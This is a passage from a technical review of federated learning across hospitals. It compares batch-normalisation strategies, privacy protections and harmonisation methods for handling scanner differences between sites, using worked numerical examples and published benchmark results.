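This is encouraging, but the results are plots for a single altered site. Pérez-Corral and colleagues report no detection rate, false alarm rate or threshold, and no comparison with simpler signals such as weight distance. Noise and rotation also differ from a change of scanner, which may alter contrast more subtly. Their first experiment suggests that strong label skew, which is common in hospital data, would cause false alarms.

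The score also relies on most sites being alike. If half the hospitals in a consortium use one maker's scanners and half use another's, neither group is an outlier. But when the sites are very similar, the MAD is close to zero and a trivial difference can produce a high score. Because $D$ measures how much local training changes the model, a small hospital that takes only a few steps per round could look normal even with an unusual scanner.

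A hospital consortium would also struggle to assemble the probe set, because sampling evenly from all sites would mean sharing patients' images. The consortium could use public or synthetic images instead, but they would have to resemble scans from all the hospitals. Film mammograms, for example, might activate units that a probe set of digital images does not.

### What the summaries reveal about patients

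A summary that helps the server detect a shifted site may also help someone identify a patient. The risk is highest for small groups. If a class has only one patient, its average feature vector is that patient's feature vector. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that averages over few cases can closely resemble individual cases.

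Differential privacy is the usual protection. A site adds enough random noise that replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Some versions allow a small chance that this bound fails. Smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. For a class average, the site scales any feature vector longer than a limit $R$ down to length $R$, then adds normally distributed noise to each feature with standard deviation $2R\sigma/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the class and $\sigma$ depends on the required privacy.

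With $R=1$, $\sigma=1$ and 512 features, the noise vector for a class of 500 cases is about 0.09 long. For a class of five it is about 9 long, while the average can't be longer than 1. The noise must also grow with the square root of the number of rounds in which the site sends an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the damage by adding less noise to the features that best separate the classes. This suits classification, but the features that best reveal a scanner difference may be among the noisier ones.

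Attacks in published tests have had mixed success. *FedDyMem* (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular texture image was in a site's training data. The attack's AUC was 0.75 when sites shared raw features, 0.60 when they shared FedAvg updates, and 0.53, close to guessing, when they shared compressed features. The attack on raw features found 39% of the training images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other images. In *PROTEAN* (2025), an attack on shared class averages and model parameters recovered only the average profile of a class. The classes were types of network attack, so the result offers limited reassurance about rare diagnoses.

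Normalisation statistics can help an attacker reconstruct images from gradients. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost detail when the attacker didn't know the batch's exact statistics. Running averages over many batches reveal less than the statistics of one batch, but a small hospital has few batches to average. Researchers have also reconstructed medical images, though *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that these attacks relied heavily on prior knowledge of what such images look like.

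Feroma's profiles protect patients' privacy less than Li, Fenoglio and colleagues suggest. They set $\varepsilon=10$ for each number in the profile and state that this also holds for the whole profile. By standard accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values add up across all the numbers one patient affects, and each patient affects at least 40. They also base the noise on the size of the whole site, which adds too little noise to the statistics of a rare class. The feature ranges in the first step have no noise added, and each is an exact value from one image.

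### How privacy protection hides a shifted site

Noise that protects patients can also hide differences between hospitals. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues measured Feroma's accuracy on MNIST at several noise levels, with severe differences between sites:

| $\varepsilon$ | Feature shift | Label skew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 97.3% |
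| No noise | 85.8% | 97.2% |

Strong noise did no harm under label skew but lowered performance by 28 points under feature shift, the case that matters for scanners. The results at $\varepsilon=1$ also varied widely between runs.

Secure aggregation creates a different obstacle because the server can compute the sum of the sites' updates but cannot see any individual update. In a simplified version, hospitals A and B agree on a secret random number, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the practical version, in which sites first round their updates to whole numbers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) encodes each site's aggregation weight in the protected message along with its update.

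The server then has no individual models to run on a probe set and no individual statistics to compare. *CQSA* (2026) makes the same point about finding sites that deliberately send harmful updates. Group testing may be a way around this, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) attributes it to FedGT. The server examines the sums from overlapping groups of sites and looks for a site that belongs to every suspicious group. A subtle scanner difference would be harder to see in a group's sum than in a single model.

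Alternatively, the hospitals could look for the shift themselves. Secure aggregation can produce the overall mean and variance of each feature, and each hospital can compare these with its own values. This method needs more than two hospitals, because with two, either one can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's.

In *Shift Happens*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) use protected hardware instead. Sites send encrypted features to an isolated part of the server's processor, which compares them without showing them to the server's operator. They cite an overhead of about 5% for one such system. The sites have to trust the hardware and the software running on it.

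### Shift after deployment

A hospital whose data matched the other sites' during training can change later, for example when it replaces a scanner. Staff usually know about a new machine, but they may pay less attention to a software update or a protocol change, and new images have no labels at first.

Bhope and colleagues divide each site's data into time windows and use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the features in the current window with those in the previous one. They set the alarm level by repeatedly resampling features from a period without shift to estimate how large the MMD can get by chance. They tested the method with changes such as fog and snow on images, and half the sites switched to a new distribution in each window. The complete system, which trains separate models for different conditions, improved accuracy by 5.5 to 12.9 points over other methods, but those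 figures don't measure how reliably the alarm works. Their storage estimate assumes one average feature vector per site, and comparing only averages could miss a change in spread.

Their check for changes in class proportions uses labels. *Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) instead compares consecutive batches without labels. It measures the cosine distance between the batches' average predictions. It also scales each image's feature vector to length 1, averages the vectors in each batch, and takes half the cosine distance between the two averages. The mean of these two measures, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the site's model adapts.

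For example, suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and a model's average prediction changes from 90% benign and 10% malignant to 60% and 40%. The cosine distance between the two averages is 0.11. If the same change happens in ten equal steps as a detector slowly degrades, no step has a distance above 0.002, and the distances add up to only about 0.01. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference period, such as the month after installation, would reveal the gradual change. The second measure also misses a change that multiplies all the features by the same amount, because it scales every feature vector to length 1.

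Neither measure can show whether a shift comes from a new scanner or a new group of patients, though scanning some of the same patients on both machines would help.

A change in how doctors label images may not be visible in the images themselves. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues tested how many labelled examples Feroma needs to choose a suitable model for a site in that situation, and settled on 20 per class. With severe differences in labelling on MNIST, accuracy was about 79%, compared with 88% when the model to use was specified in advance.

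## Keeping normalisation statistics at each site

The statistics that help a server detect a shifted site can also help correct the shift. If each site normalises its images with its own means and variances, this can remove a difference in brightness or contrast between scanners before it reaches the next layer. The correction adds almost no computation and suits hospitals, which can store their own part of the model between rounds, but it can also erase real differences between patients.

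### The measured numbers and the learned ones

A batch normalisation layer changes each feature value $h$ to

$$\mathrm{BN}(h)=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The layer computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ from the data. Gradient descent learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ along with the network's other weights. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In a convolutional network, each filter has its own $\mu$, $\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ over all positions in all images.

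During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch. A doctor usually wants a prediction for one patient, so the layer also keeps running averages of both to use after training. After each batch, the running mean typically moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean. In ordinary FedAvg, the server averages these running statistics across sites like any other parameter.

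### Why averaged statistics fail

In the two-hospital example, A's scanner reads $x=s$ and B's reads $x=2s+1$. Suppose each hospital's model is a single batch normalisation layer. During training, A's layer computes $(x-0)/1=s$ and B's computes $(x-1)/2=s$. Both layers learn $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ and make no errors. The server then averages the two means to 0.5 and the two variances to 2.5. The finished model normalises every reading with these values, and its mean squared error is 0.24 at A and 0.17 at B, even though both hospitals learned the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

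The averaged variance is also too small, as Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning*. The variance of the combined readings includes the gap between the hospitals' means. For sites of equal size,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2=2.5+0.25=2.75$$

The corrected variance changes the errors to 0.25 and 0.13, so most of the problem remains.

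Batch normalisation also stops FedAvg from matching pooled training when every hospital takes a single step on all its images. The other images in a batch affect each image's loss through $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so a hospital's gradient depends on whose images it normalises with. In the example, both hospitals' gradients are zero at $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, so FedAvg stops there. Pooled training would normalise with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.75, which gives a gradient of 0.19 for $\gamma$ at the same point, so it would keep updating $\gamma$.

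In *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, Wang, Shi and Chang (2023) analysed this mismatch in general. Let $B_k$ bound how far site $k$'s gradient moves when the site uses its own statistics instead of the pooled ones, and let $p_k$ be the site's share of the data. Their bound on the average squared gradient during training contains the term $6\sum_k p_kB_k^2$, which doesn't shrink with more training rounds. An upper bound can't prove that some error must remain, but the example shows that error can remain.

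They also found that giving every site the same $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ isn't enough. Changing a weight changes the batch's mean and variance, so part of the gradient passes back through them, and that part also differs between sites. Their method, FedTAN, makes the sites combine their statistics at each normalisation layer, then combine the gradients of those statistics during the backward pass. A network with 20 such layers needs 61 exchanges per round instead of one, though the extra exchanges are small.

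On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer ResNet and five sites that held two classes each, FedAvg reached 45.9% accuracy. Matching only the means and variances gave 76.0%, and FedTAN gave 87.7%, compared with 91.5% for pooled training. When every site had the same class mix, FedAvg reached 91.4%, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from the difference between sites. The remedy for this label skew is to make every site normalise in the same way, but scanner differences may require each site to normalise differently.

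### SiloBN and FedBN

In *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020) proposed SiloBN for tissue images from several hospitals. Each hospital keeps its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the server averages everything else, including the learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. They argue that the mean and variance describe one hospital's images, while the learned parameters carry over between hospitals. Keeping these statistics local also avoids sending a summary of patients' data to the server. According to *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), SiloBN improved transfer between centres.

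Li and colleagues proposed FedBN, which keeps the mean, variance, scale and shift of each batch normalisation layer at the site. The server averages only the other layers. Each site ends up with a slightly different model, so FedBN is a simple form of personalisation.

Either method solves the two-hospital example. Local normalisation turns both hospitals' readings into $s$, so one shared weight has zero error at both. Without local normalisation, the best shared linear model had errors of 0.281 at A and 0.083 at B. Normalising with a single shared mean and variance, however accurate, would leave those errors unchanged, because it applies the same function, $(x-0.5)/1.66$, to both hospitals' readings, and the next layer could already compute that function.

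Li and colleagues give a similar example with a curved function, $y=\cos(wx)$. Two sites learn the weight $w$, but $x$ varies more at one site than at the other. If each site divides its $x$ by its own standard deviation, the two loss curves look alike and the average of the sites' weights works well. Averaging the standard deviations as well gives a poor model.

### FedBN's first experiments

The 2021 experiments gave each visual domain or hospital its own site. The image networks had a batch normalisation layer after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last. These are the results for the sites with the most telling differences, averaged over five runs:

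| Site | Local-only | FedAvg | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech10, DSLR camera | 78.7% | 66.9% | 83.1% |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 73.1% | 56.1% | 71.3% |
| ABIDE I, NYU | 58.0% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| ABIDE I, USM | 73.4% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| ABIDE I, UM | 64.3% | 70.7% | 68.6% |
| ABIDE I, UCLA | 57.3% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The DSLR site did 12 points worse in a FedAvg federation than alone, but 4 points better in a FedBN federation. FedBN also recovered most of what the quick-drawing site lost under FedAvg, although that site would still have done slightly better alone. Compared with FedAvg, FedBN improved results at three of the four hospitals by 0.8 to 2.9 points and lowered them at UM by 2.1. The standard deviations between runs at the hospitals ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points, so the smallest gain could be chance. All four hospitals did better with FedBN than alone.

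Li and colleagues used very small training sets, cutting every Office-Caltech10 site to 62 images and every DomainNet site to 105, for ten classes. The test sets can be small too. In *FedWon* (2023), Zhuang and Lyu repeated the Office-Caltech10 comparison, and in two of their tables every DSLR score is a multiple of 1/32. This suggests that the site had only 32 test images, in which case one image would change the score by about three percentage points.

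A site with a lot of data gains much less from federated training than a site with little, and may do better alone. On SVHN, the photographed house numbers in Digit-Five, local-only training scored 12.1% with 74 images per site, compared with 32.0% for FedBN. With 7,438 images per site, the scores were 85.7% and 86.9%. On MNIST-M, digits on coloured backgrounds, a site with 7,438 images scored 93.3% alone and 91.4% with FedBN. FedBN beat FedAvg in all three cases.

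### What the convergence proof assumes

Li and colleagues also proved that FedBN's training loss falls at least as fast as FedAvg's, but in a setting very different from a hospital's network. Their network has two layers, and its width must grow with the fourth power of the total number of training images. Every site takes one gradient step per round, so the local models can't drift apart during the round. The inputs have a mean of zero at every site, so sites can differ in the spread of their inputs but not in the average. The constant offset of Hospital B's scanner violates this assumption.

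The proof compares two matrices that have a row and a column for each training image. FedAvg's matrix has an entry for every pair of images. FedBN's matrix has zeros for pairs from different sites, because those sites don't share a scale. The smallest eigenvalue of each matrix sets the guaranteed speed of training. For two sites with one image each, the matrices might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

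with smallest eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1. Replacing the cross-site entries with zeros can never lower the smallest eigenvalue, so FedBN's guarantee is at least as good.

The result is about how fast the model fits its training images and does not cover how well it does on new patients. A separate scale for each site gives the model more freedom, which makes fitting easier whether or not the scanners really differ.

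### When normalising erases a real difference

Now suppose hospital B's patients are sicker, so that $s$ averages 1 there instead of 0. B's readings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and its layer turns them into $(x-3)/2=s-1$. Hospital A's layer still gives $s$. A patient with $s=1$ gets a value of 1 at A and 0 at B. The layers have removed both the scanner difference and the real difference between the two groups of patients.

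FedBN can relearn the difference between the hospitals that normalisation removes. B has labelled patients, so training raises B's own offset $\beta$ to 1 and its predictions become exact again. With SiloBN, the hospitals share one offset. The correct offset is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the shared one averages to 0.5. The model then overestimates every patient at A and underestimates every patient at B by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25 at both. Later shared layers can't correct this, because the normalised values have the same distribution at the two hospitals.

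A new hospital without labels is worse off because it cannot learn an offset. Suppose the original A and B, whose patients are equally healthy, train the model, so every offset is 0. A third hospital, whose patients average $s=1$, then uses the finished model with the mean and variance of its own scans. Its layer outputs $s-1$, so the model underestimates $s$ by 1 for every patient. FedBN and SiloBN both make this error.

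Local normalisation can also create a difference between hospitals where there was none. Suppose a feature equals 0 for every benign lesion and 1 for every malignant one. After local normalisation, a malignant lesion has a value of 2.7 at the digital mammography site, where 12% of lesions are malignant, and 1.2 at the film site, where 41% are. This may have contributed to FedBN's poor results on those mammograms, though each site's own scale and offset could in principle undo it.

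In the extreme case, a site has only one class. Guerraoui and colleagues placed ten well-separated classes in a circle and gave one class to each of ten sites. Normalising with pooled statistics shrinks the circle but keeps the classes apart. Normalising with each site's own statistics subtracts each class's own average, which moves all ten classes to the centre, where they overlap.

In the CIFAR-10 test by Wang, Shi and Chang, where each site trained on two classes, FedBN and SiloBN both scored about 19% on all ten classes, close to the 20% a site would score by recognising only its own two classes perfectly. The test puts methods that fit a model to each site at a disadvantage, since a site would normally see only its own classes. But a hospital can meet a diagnosis that was missing from its training images.

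### Small batches, new sites and new scanners

A batch has to be large enough to give reliable estimates of the mean and variance. With two images and one value per image, the normalised values are always $-1$ and $1$, whether the original values differed by 0.1 or by 5. Convolutional layers are less affected because they also average over positions in the image. Still, networks for three-dimensional scans often train on batches of one or two because larger batches don't fit in memory.

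Zhuang and Lyu found that, at a batch size of 32, FedBN averaged 71.4% over the four Office-Caltech10 sites, compared with 66.3% for FedAvg. At a batch size of 2, both averaged 72.7%. FedBN still did better than FedAvg on the DSLR site but worse on the other three.

A site that took no part in training has no statistics or learned parameters of its own. For SiloBN, Andreux and colleagues suggest measuring $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on a batch of the new hospital's images and leaving all other parameters unchanged. Li and colleagues do the same for FedBN, using the average of the training sites' scales and offsets. Both methods need images from the new hospital but no labels. With 100 patients, the typical error in the mean is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. For the hospital's first patient, there is no batch from which to estimate the statistics.

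FedBN's gain over FedAvg has varied. On two versions of MNIST with thinned, thickened, swollen or broken strokes, FedBN beat FedAvg by only about one point. When Zhuang and Lyu trained on three Office-Caltech10 sites and tested on the webcam images, FedAvg scored 52.5% and FedBN scored 61.0% with the training sites' normalisation parameters averaged. FedBN scored 87.5% on those images when the webcam site took part in training. A hospital that did not take part in training may therefore get lower accuracy than the participating hospitals report.

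Local statistics can also go out of date. If hospital B replaces its scanner with one like A's but keeps its old mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, its layer outputs $(s-1)/2$ and the error rises from 0 to 0.5. B can fix this without labels by recomputing the statistics on images from the new scanner, provided its mix of patients hasn't changed at the same time.

### Normalising each image by itself

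Group normalisation works on one image at a time instead of a batch. It splits the image's features into groups, then subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation treats all the features as one group. Both methods normalise an image the same way at every site, during and after training, so there are no running statistics to average or keep. They still learn a scale and an offset for each feature.

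Suppose a patient's features in one layer are 1, 2 and 3 at hospital A, and hospital B's scanner doubles each feature and adds 1, giving 3, 5 and 7. Layer normalisation turns both sets into $-1.22$, 0 and $1.22$. It would also give these values for another patient at A whose features were 2, 3 and 4. It therefore erases a difference between patients that raises every feature equally, but keeps an average difference between hospitals that affects only some features, even if the scanner causes it.

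Under label skew, group normalisation scored higher than batch normalisation in one test and lower in another. In the two-class test by Wang, Shi and Chang, it scored 82.7%, compared with 45.9% for FedAvg with batch normalisation. But when Zhuang and Lyu split CIFAR-10 among 100 sites with strong label skew, it scored 21.5%, compared with 36.0% for batch normalisation. The two tests differed in the number of sites, the network and the degree of skew.

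### Better shared statistics

Another group of methods tries to give all sites the same accurate statistics. FixBN uses ordinary batch normalisation for the first part of training, then freezes the averaged running statistics. After that, every site normalises with the frozen values, so training and testing use the same statistics. The variance the server computes still leaves out the differences between the sites' means.

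Federated BatchNorm, proposed by Guerraoui and colleagues, adds the missing term. In each round, every site normalises with the shared statistics from earlier rounds and sends the values it measured to the server, which combines them using the full variance formula. With ten sites that each held one class of CIFAR-10, ordinary batch normalisation reached about 17% accuracy, FixBN 75% and Federated BatchNorm 80%, the same as pooled training. However, the sites communicated after every batch, so their models had no time to drift apart.

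Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, tested the same methods under harder conditions, with only a few sites training in each round, each for a full epoch. With 100 sites and moderate label skew on CIFAR-10, Federated BatchNorm scored 73.9%, below the 75.8% of ordinary batch normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 500 sites and ten per round, it scored 4.9% and ordinary batch normalisation scored 24.0%. Hospitals can all take part in every round but train for many steps between averages, so their conditions fall between those of the two studies.

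Their own method mixes the two kinds of statistics. A site normalises with

$$\hat\mu=(1-a)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}+a\,\mu_{\text{global}},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=(1-a)\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}+a\,\sigma^2_{\text{global}}$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, and each site learns its own value for each feature and never sends it. To get the global values, every site first runs its images through the unchanged global model and measures the statistics, and only then starts training. Since all the sites measure with the same weights, the server can combine the results correctly. The finished model uses only the global values.

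Hybrid normalisation reached 78.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task. When Chen, Xu and colleagues replaced its separate measuring step with ordinary running averages, accuracy fell to 72.3%. When they kept that step but normalised with batch statistics alone, accuracy was 76.3%, so the measuring step mattered more than mixing statistics. On CIFAR-100, cutting the batch size from 32 to 2 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with ordinary batch normalisation and by 2.2 points with the hybrid version.

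All these tests used label skew. In the two-hospital example, shared statistics can't remove the difference between the scanners, even if they are exact. Hybrid normalisation would remove part of the difference during training by using batch statistics, but that part would return in the finished model, which uses the global statistics.

### Networks without normalisation

FedWon, the method that Zhuang and Lyu developed, removes the normalisation layers and standardises the weights instead. If a filter has $N$ weights $W_j$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, the network uses

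$$\hat W_j=g\,\frac{W_j-m}{d\sqrt N}$$

where $g$ sets the overall scale. This keeps the features in a workable range without measuring any data, so no statistics can differ between sites. The server averages all the parameters, and every site receives the same model.

The standardised weights of a filter add up to zero, so the first layer ignores a constant offset added by a scanner. For example, a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one outputs 5 for pixels of 3 and 8, and it still outputs 5 if a scanner adds 1 to both. If the scanner also doubles the readings, the output becomes 10, so later layers still have to deal with the gain.

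Removing normalisation without standardising the weights works badly. At a batch size of 32, accuracy on the four Office-Caltech10 sites was 14 to 28 points lower without standardised weights than with them. With standardised weights, the local models' feature maps were very similar across sites, with an average cosine similarity close to 1, while those of FedAvg and FedBN differed visibly.

### Comparing the methods under feature shift

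Zhuang and Lyu tested most of these methods on the same three benchmarks, with one visual domain per site. The scores are averages over the sites and three runs.

| Method | Normalisation numbers that sites share | Digit-Five | Office-Caltech10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | None | 83.1% | 66.3% | 42.9% |
| FedAvg | Measured and learned | 86.5% | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| SiloBN | Learned | 86.5% | 65.8% | 40.8% |
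| FixBN | Measured (later frozen) and learned | 86.5% | 65.5% | 40.3% |
| FedBN | None | 88.4% | 71.4% | 46.8% |
| Group normalisation | Learned | 88.0% | 70.9% | 41.1% |
| Layer normalisation | Learned | 87.1% | 61.8% | 36.7% |
| FedWon | None exist | 88.5% | 75.6% | 51.1% |

FixBN did no better than FedAvg, as the two-hospital example would suggest. SiloBN's result is more surprising, because local statistics alone solved that example. Zhuang and Lyu explain that SiloBN wasn't mainly designed for sites with different domains, but it was made for tissue images from several hospitals. FedBN scored 2 to 6 points higher than SiloBN, and the only difference between them is that FedBN also keeps each site's scale and offset local. On these benchmarks, keeping the scale and offset local seems to account for most of FedBN's advantage.

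*FedStein* (Gupta, Jangid and Sethi, 2024) offers some further support. Its method reverses SiloBN, so sites share the measured statistics, after a statistical correction that shrinks them towards zero, and keep the learned parameters local. It scored 88.1% on Digit-Five and 72.1% on Office-Caltech10, close to FedBN in the table. Nearly all the paper's comparison figures are identical to those of Zhuang and Lyu, so it isn't an independent check on them. But its figures for FedBN are lower than theirs, which makes its own gains look larger.

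The explanation may lie in the benchmarks. Different patterns are useful for sketches and photographs, and a site's own scale can strengthen the features that work for sketches. Two scanners that differ mainly in brightness and contrast are closer to the two-hospital example, so local statistics may help more there. The table contains no hospital data to test this.

The ranking also depends on the network. With a deeper ResNet on Office-Caltech10, group normalisation fell just below FedAvg, at 55.5% compared with 56.7%, and layer normalisation fell to 41.0%. FedBN reached 68.8% and FedWon 71.7%.

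On skin lesions from the six FedISIC centres, FedBN scored higher than FedAvg at two centres and lower at four. The average scores were 0.37 for FedAvg, 0.36 for FedBN and 0.49 for FedWon, which did best at every centre. The scores probably give each diagnosis equal weight, since a model that always named the most common diagnosis would be right 94% of the time at one centre. Zhuang and Lyu trained the network from scratch for 50 rounds and don't report local-only results, so it isn't clear whether any centre benefited from federated training. The centres have both label skew and different equipment, and local normalisation is most likely to remove real differences between their cases when the two occur together.

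### What remains in transformers

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which has no running mean or variance for a site to keep. SiloBN therefore has no equivalent in these networks, and FedBN, applied literally, is the same as FedAvg.

Layer normalisation still has learned scales and offsets, and each site could keep its own. In a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks and 768 features, these make up about 38,000 of some 86 million parameters. If a feature equals $s$ at hospital A and $2s+1$ at hospital B, and the normalisation step hasn't already removed the difference, B can recover $s$ with a scale of 0.5 and an offset of $-0.5$.

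But B would have to learn these two numbers from labelled patients, while a batch normalisation layer measures the scanner's effect from any set of scans. A transformer therefore loses the easiest part of the method, which let a new hospital adjust the model without labels. The layer normalisation results in the table come from convolutional networks designed around the layer it replaced, so they are a poor guide to how a transformer would perform.

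## Making images or features alike across sites

Local normalisation matches only the mean and spread of each feature, but scanners can also differ in colour, sharpness and noise. A larger family of methods tries to remove the differences between sites more directly. Some alter the images before the network receives them. Others add a term to the training loss that penalises site-dependent features. Most aim to train one shared model.

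### The bound behind the idea

The theory comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier $h$ that was trained elsewhere. If A is the training hospital and B the new one, the error rates satisfy

$$\varepsilon_B(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_A(h)+D(A,B)+\lambda^*$$

$\varepsilon_A(h)$ is the error at A, which training reduces. $D(A,B)$ measures how far apart the two hospitals' data are. Two classifiers may disagree on a different share of patients at each hospital, and $D$ is the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of classifiers. $\lambda^*$ is the lowest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single classifier can reach. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* explains that when $\lambda^*$ is small, only the other two terms matter, and feature-matching methods try to reduce both.

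In the two-hospital example, where A's scanner reads $x=s$ and B's reads $x=2s+1$, suppose the task is to say whether $s$ is above 0, using a cut-off on the reading. Hospital A's cut-off is 0 and makes no errors there. Two cut-offs disagree on the readings between them, and the share of patients in that range differs most between the hospitals when the cut-offs are $-1.85$ and $1.18$, which enclose 85% of A's patients and 46% of B's. So $D$ is 0.39. The best shared cut-off is also 0, with an error of 0.19 at B, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.19. The bound on B's error is therefore $0 + 0.39 + 0.19 = 0.58$, which is higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, while the true error is 0.19. The bound is too loose to predict performance, but it suggests what to reduce. If B converts its readings to $(x-1)/2$, all three terms become zero.

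Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *FedCiR*, extended the bound to federated learning. The target is now the mixture of all sites' data, and the bound applies to features instead of raw images:

$$\varepsilon(h)\;\le\;\sum_k p(k)\,\varepsilon_k(h_k)+\sum_k p(k)\,d(R_k,\tilde R)$$

Here $p(k)$ is site $k$'s weight, $\varepsilon_k(h_k)$ is the error of its own classifier on its own data, $R_k$ is the distribution of its features, and $\tilde R$ is the distribution of all sites' features together. Li, Lin and colleagues drop the third term because they assume that the same input has the same label at every site. They give the example of a photograph of a dog, which people label by the same criteria everywhere. The readings from the two hospitals' scanners do not satisfy this assumption.

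Training a linear classifier to tell two sites' features apart gives an estimate of the distance between the sites. If the classifier's test error is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

### Making the images alike

The simplest correction for MRI is to subtract each scan's mean intensity and divide by its standard deviation. This removes any gain and offset that apply to the whole scan, though it can also erase a real difference, such as the extra brightness of a large tumour.

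Stain normalisation does something similar for tissue slides, using the way dyes absorb light. Let $I$ be the light that reaches the camera in the red, green and blue channels, and $I_0$ the light with no tissue in the way. Then

$$-\log_{10}(I/I_0)=Wc$$

where $W$ holds the colours of the two dyes and $c$ the amount of each dye at that pixel. A hospital estimates its own $W$, solves for $c$, and redraws the image with a reference $W$ that all hospitals share. For example, one unit of a dye might let through 25% of the red light at hospital A and 40% at hospital B. After redrawing, it lets through the same share at both. The reference is only six numbers, so the hospitals don't have to exchange images. The method leaves differences in focus and resolution untouched.

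ComBat, which statisticians first developed for batches of gene measurements, works on a table of measurements, such as brain volumes or connectivity values. For patient $j$ at site $i$, it models a measurement as

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta x_{ij}+\gamma_i+\delta_i e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is a known characteristic such as age, $\gamma_i$ is the site's offset, $\delta_i$ is its scale, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. ComBat estimates $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_i$ and removes them, but keeps the part that age explains. Suppose the cortex averages 2.5 mm thick among 60-year-olds at one hospital and 2.6 mm among 70-year-olds at another, and thins by 0.01 mm a year. Age alone predicts 2.4 mm at the second hospital, so ComBat subtracts 0.2 mm there. Matching the two averages would have subtracted only 0.1 mm and erased the effect of age. ComBat can't separate the scanner from the disease if every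 patient at one hospital is ill and every patient at the other is healthy.

#### Exchanging Fourier amplitudes

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The amplitudes of the long waves mostly reflect brightness and broad contrast, while the phases carry much of the information about outlines. FedDG, a method for outlining organs in medical images, uses this split to lend one site's appearance to another:

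1. Each site transforms its images and shares the amplitudes. The phases stay at the site.
2. During local training, the site takes an image of its own and an amplitude spectrum from another site. It replaces the amplitudes $a$ of the long waves with $(1-\lambda)a+\lambda a'$, where $a'$ comes from the other site.
3. It reverses the transform using its own phases, which gives its own anatomy with a different appearance.
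4. It trains on both versions of the image with the same label.

A row of four pixels with values 2, 4, 6 and 4 has an amplitude of 16 for the constant part (the sum of the pixels) and 4 for the wave that spans the row once. Another site's row, 11, 7, 3 and 7, has amplitudes of 28 and 8. With $\lambda=1$, the first row takes on the other site's amplitudes and becomes 3, 7, 11 and 7. Its brightness and contrast now match the other site's, but its brightest pixel is still the third, while the other site's is the first. With $\lambda=0.5$, the two rows' amplitudes are averaged, and the first row becomes 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 5.5.

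FedDG and HarmoFL both split images into amplitude and phase. FedDG uses the amplitudes to give each site a variety of appearances, while HarmoFL gives every image the same average amplitudes, which the server combines across sites. Exchanging only low-frequency amplitudes can't correct differences in fine detail, such as the sharpness set by a CT reconstruction filter or the grain of film.

Yang, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Diversification and Adaptation for Federated Domain Generalization*, compared FedDG with other methods on PACS. Three sites each trained on one visual domain, and the fourth domain was used for testing. Average accuracy was 77.4% for FedAvg and 82.5% for FedDG. FedDG's gain over FedAvg was 11 points when the unseen domain was art paintings and less than one point when it was cartoons. This is consistent with FedDG changing colour and contrast but not shape.

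### Borrowing other sites' feature statistics

Sites can exchange styles inside the network instead of exchanging image spectra. Yang and colleagues use the statistics that batch normalisation layers already hold. At each layer, a site normalises its features twice, once with its own mean and standard deviation and once with

$$\mu_\Delta=u\,\mu_{\text{local}}+(1-u)\,\mu_{\text{global}},\qquad \sigma_\Delta=u\,\sigma_{\text{local}}+(1-u)\,\sigma_{\text{global}}$$

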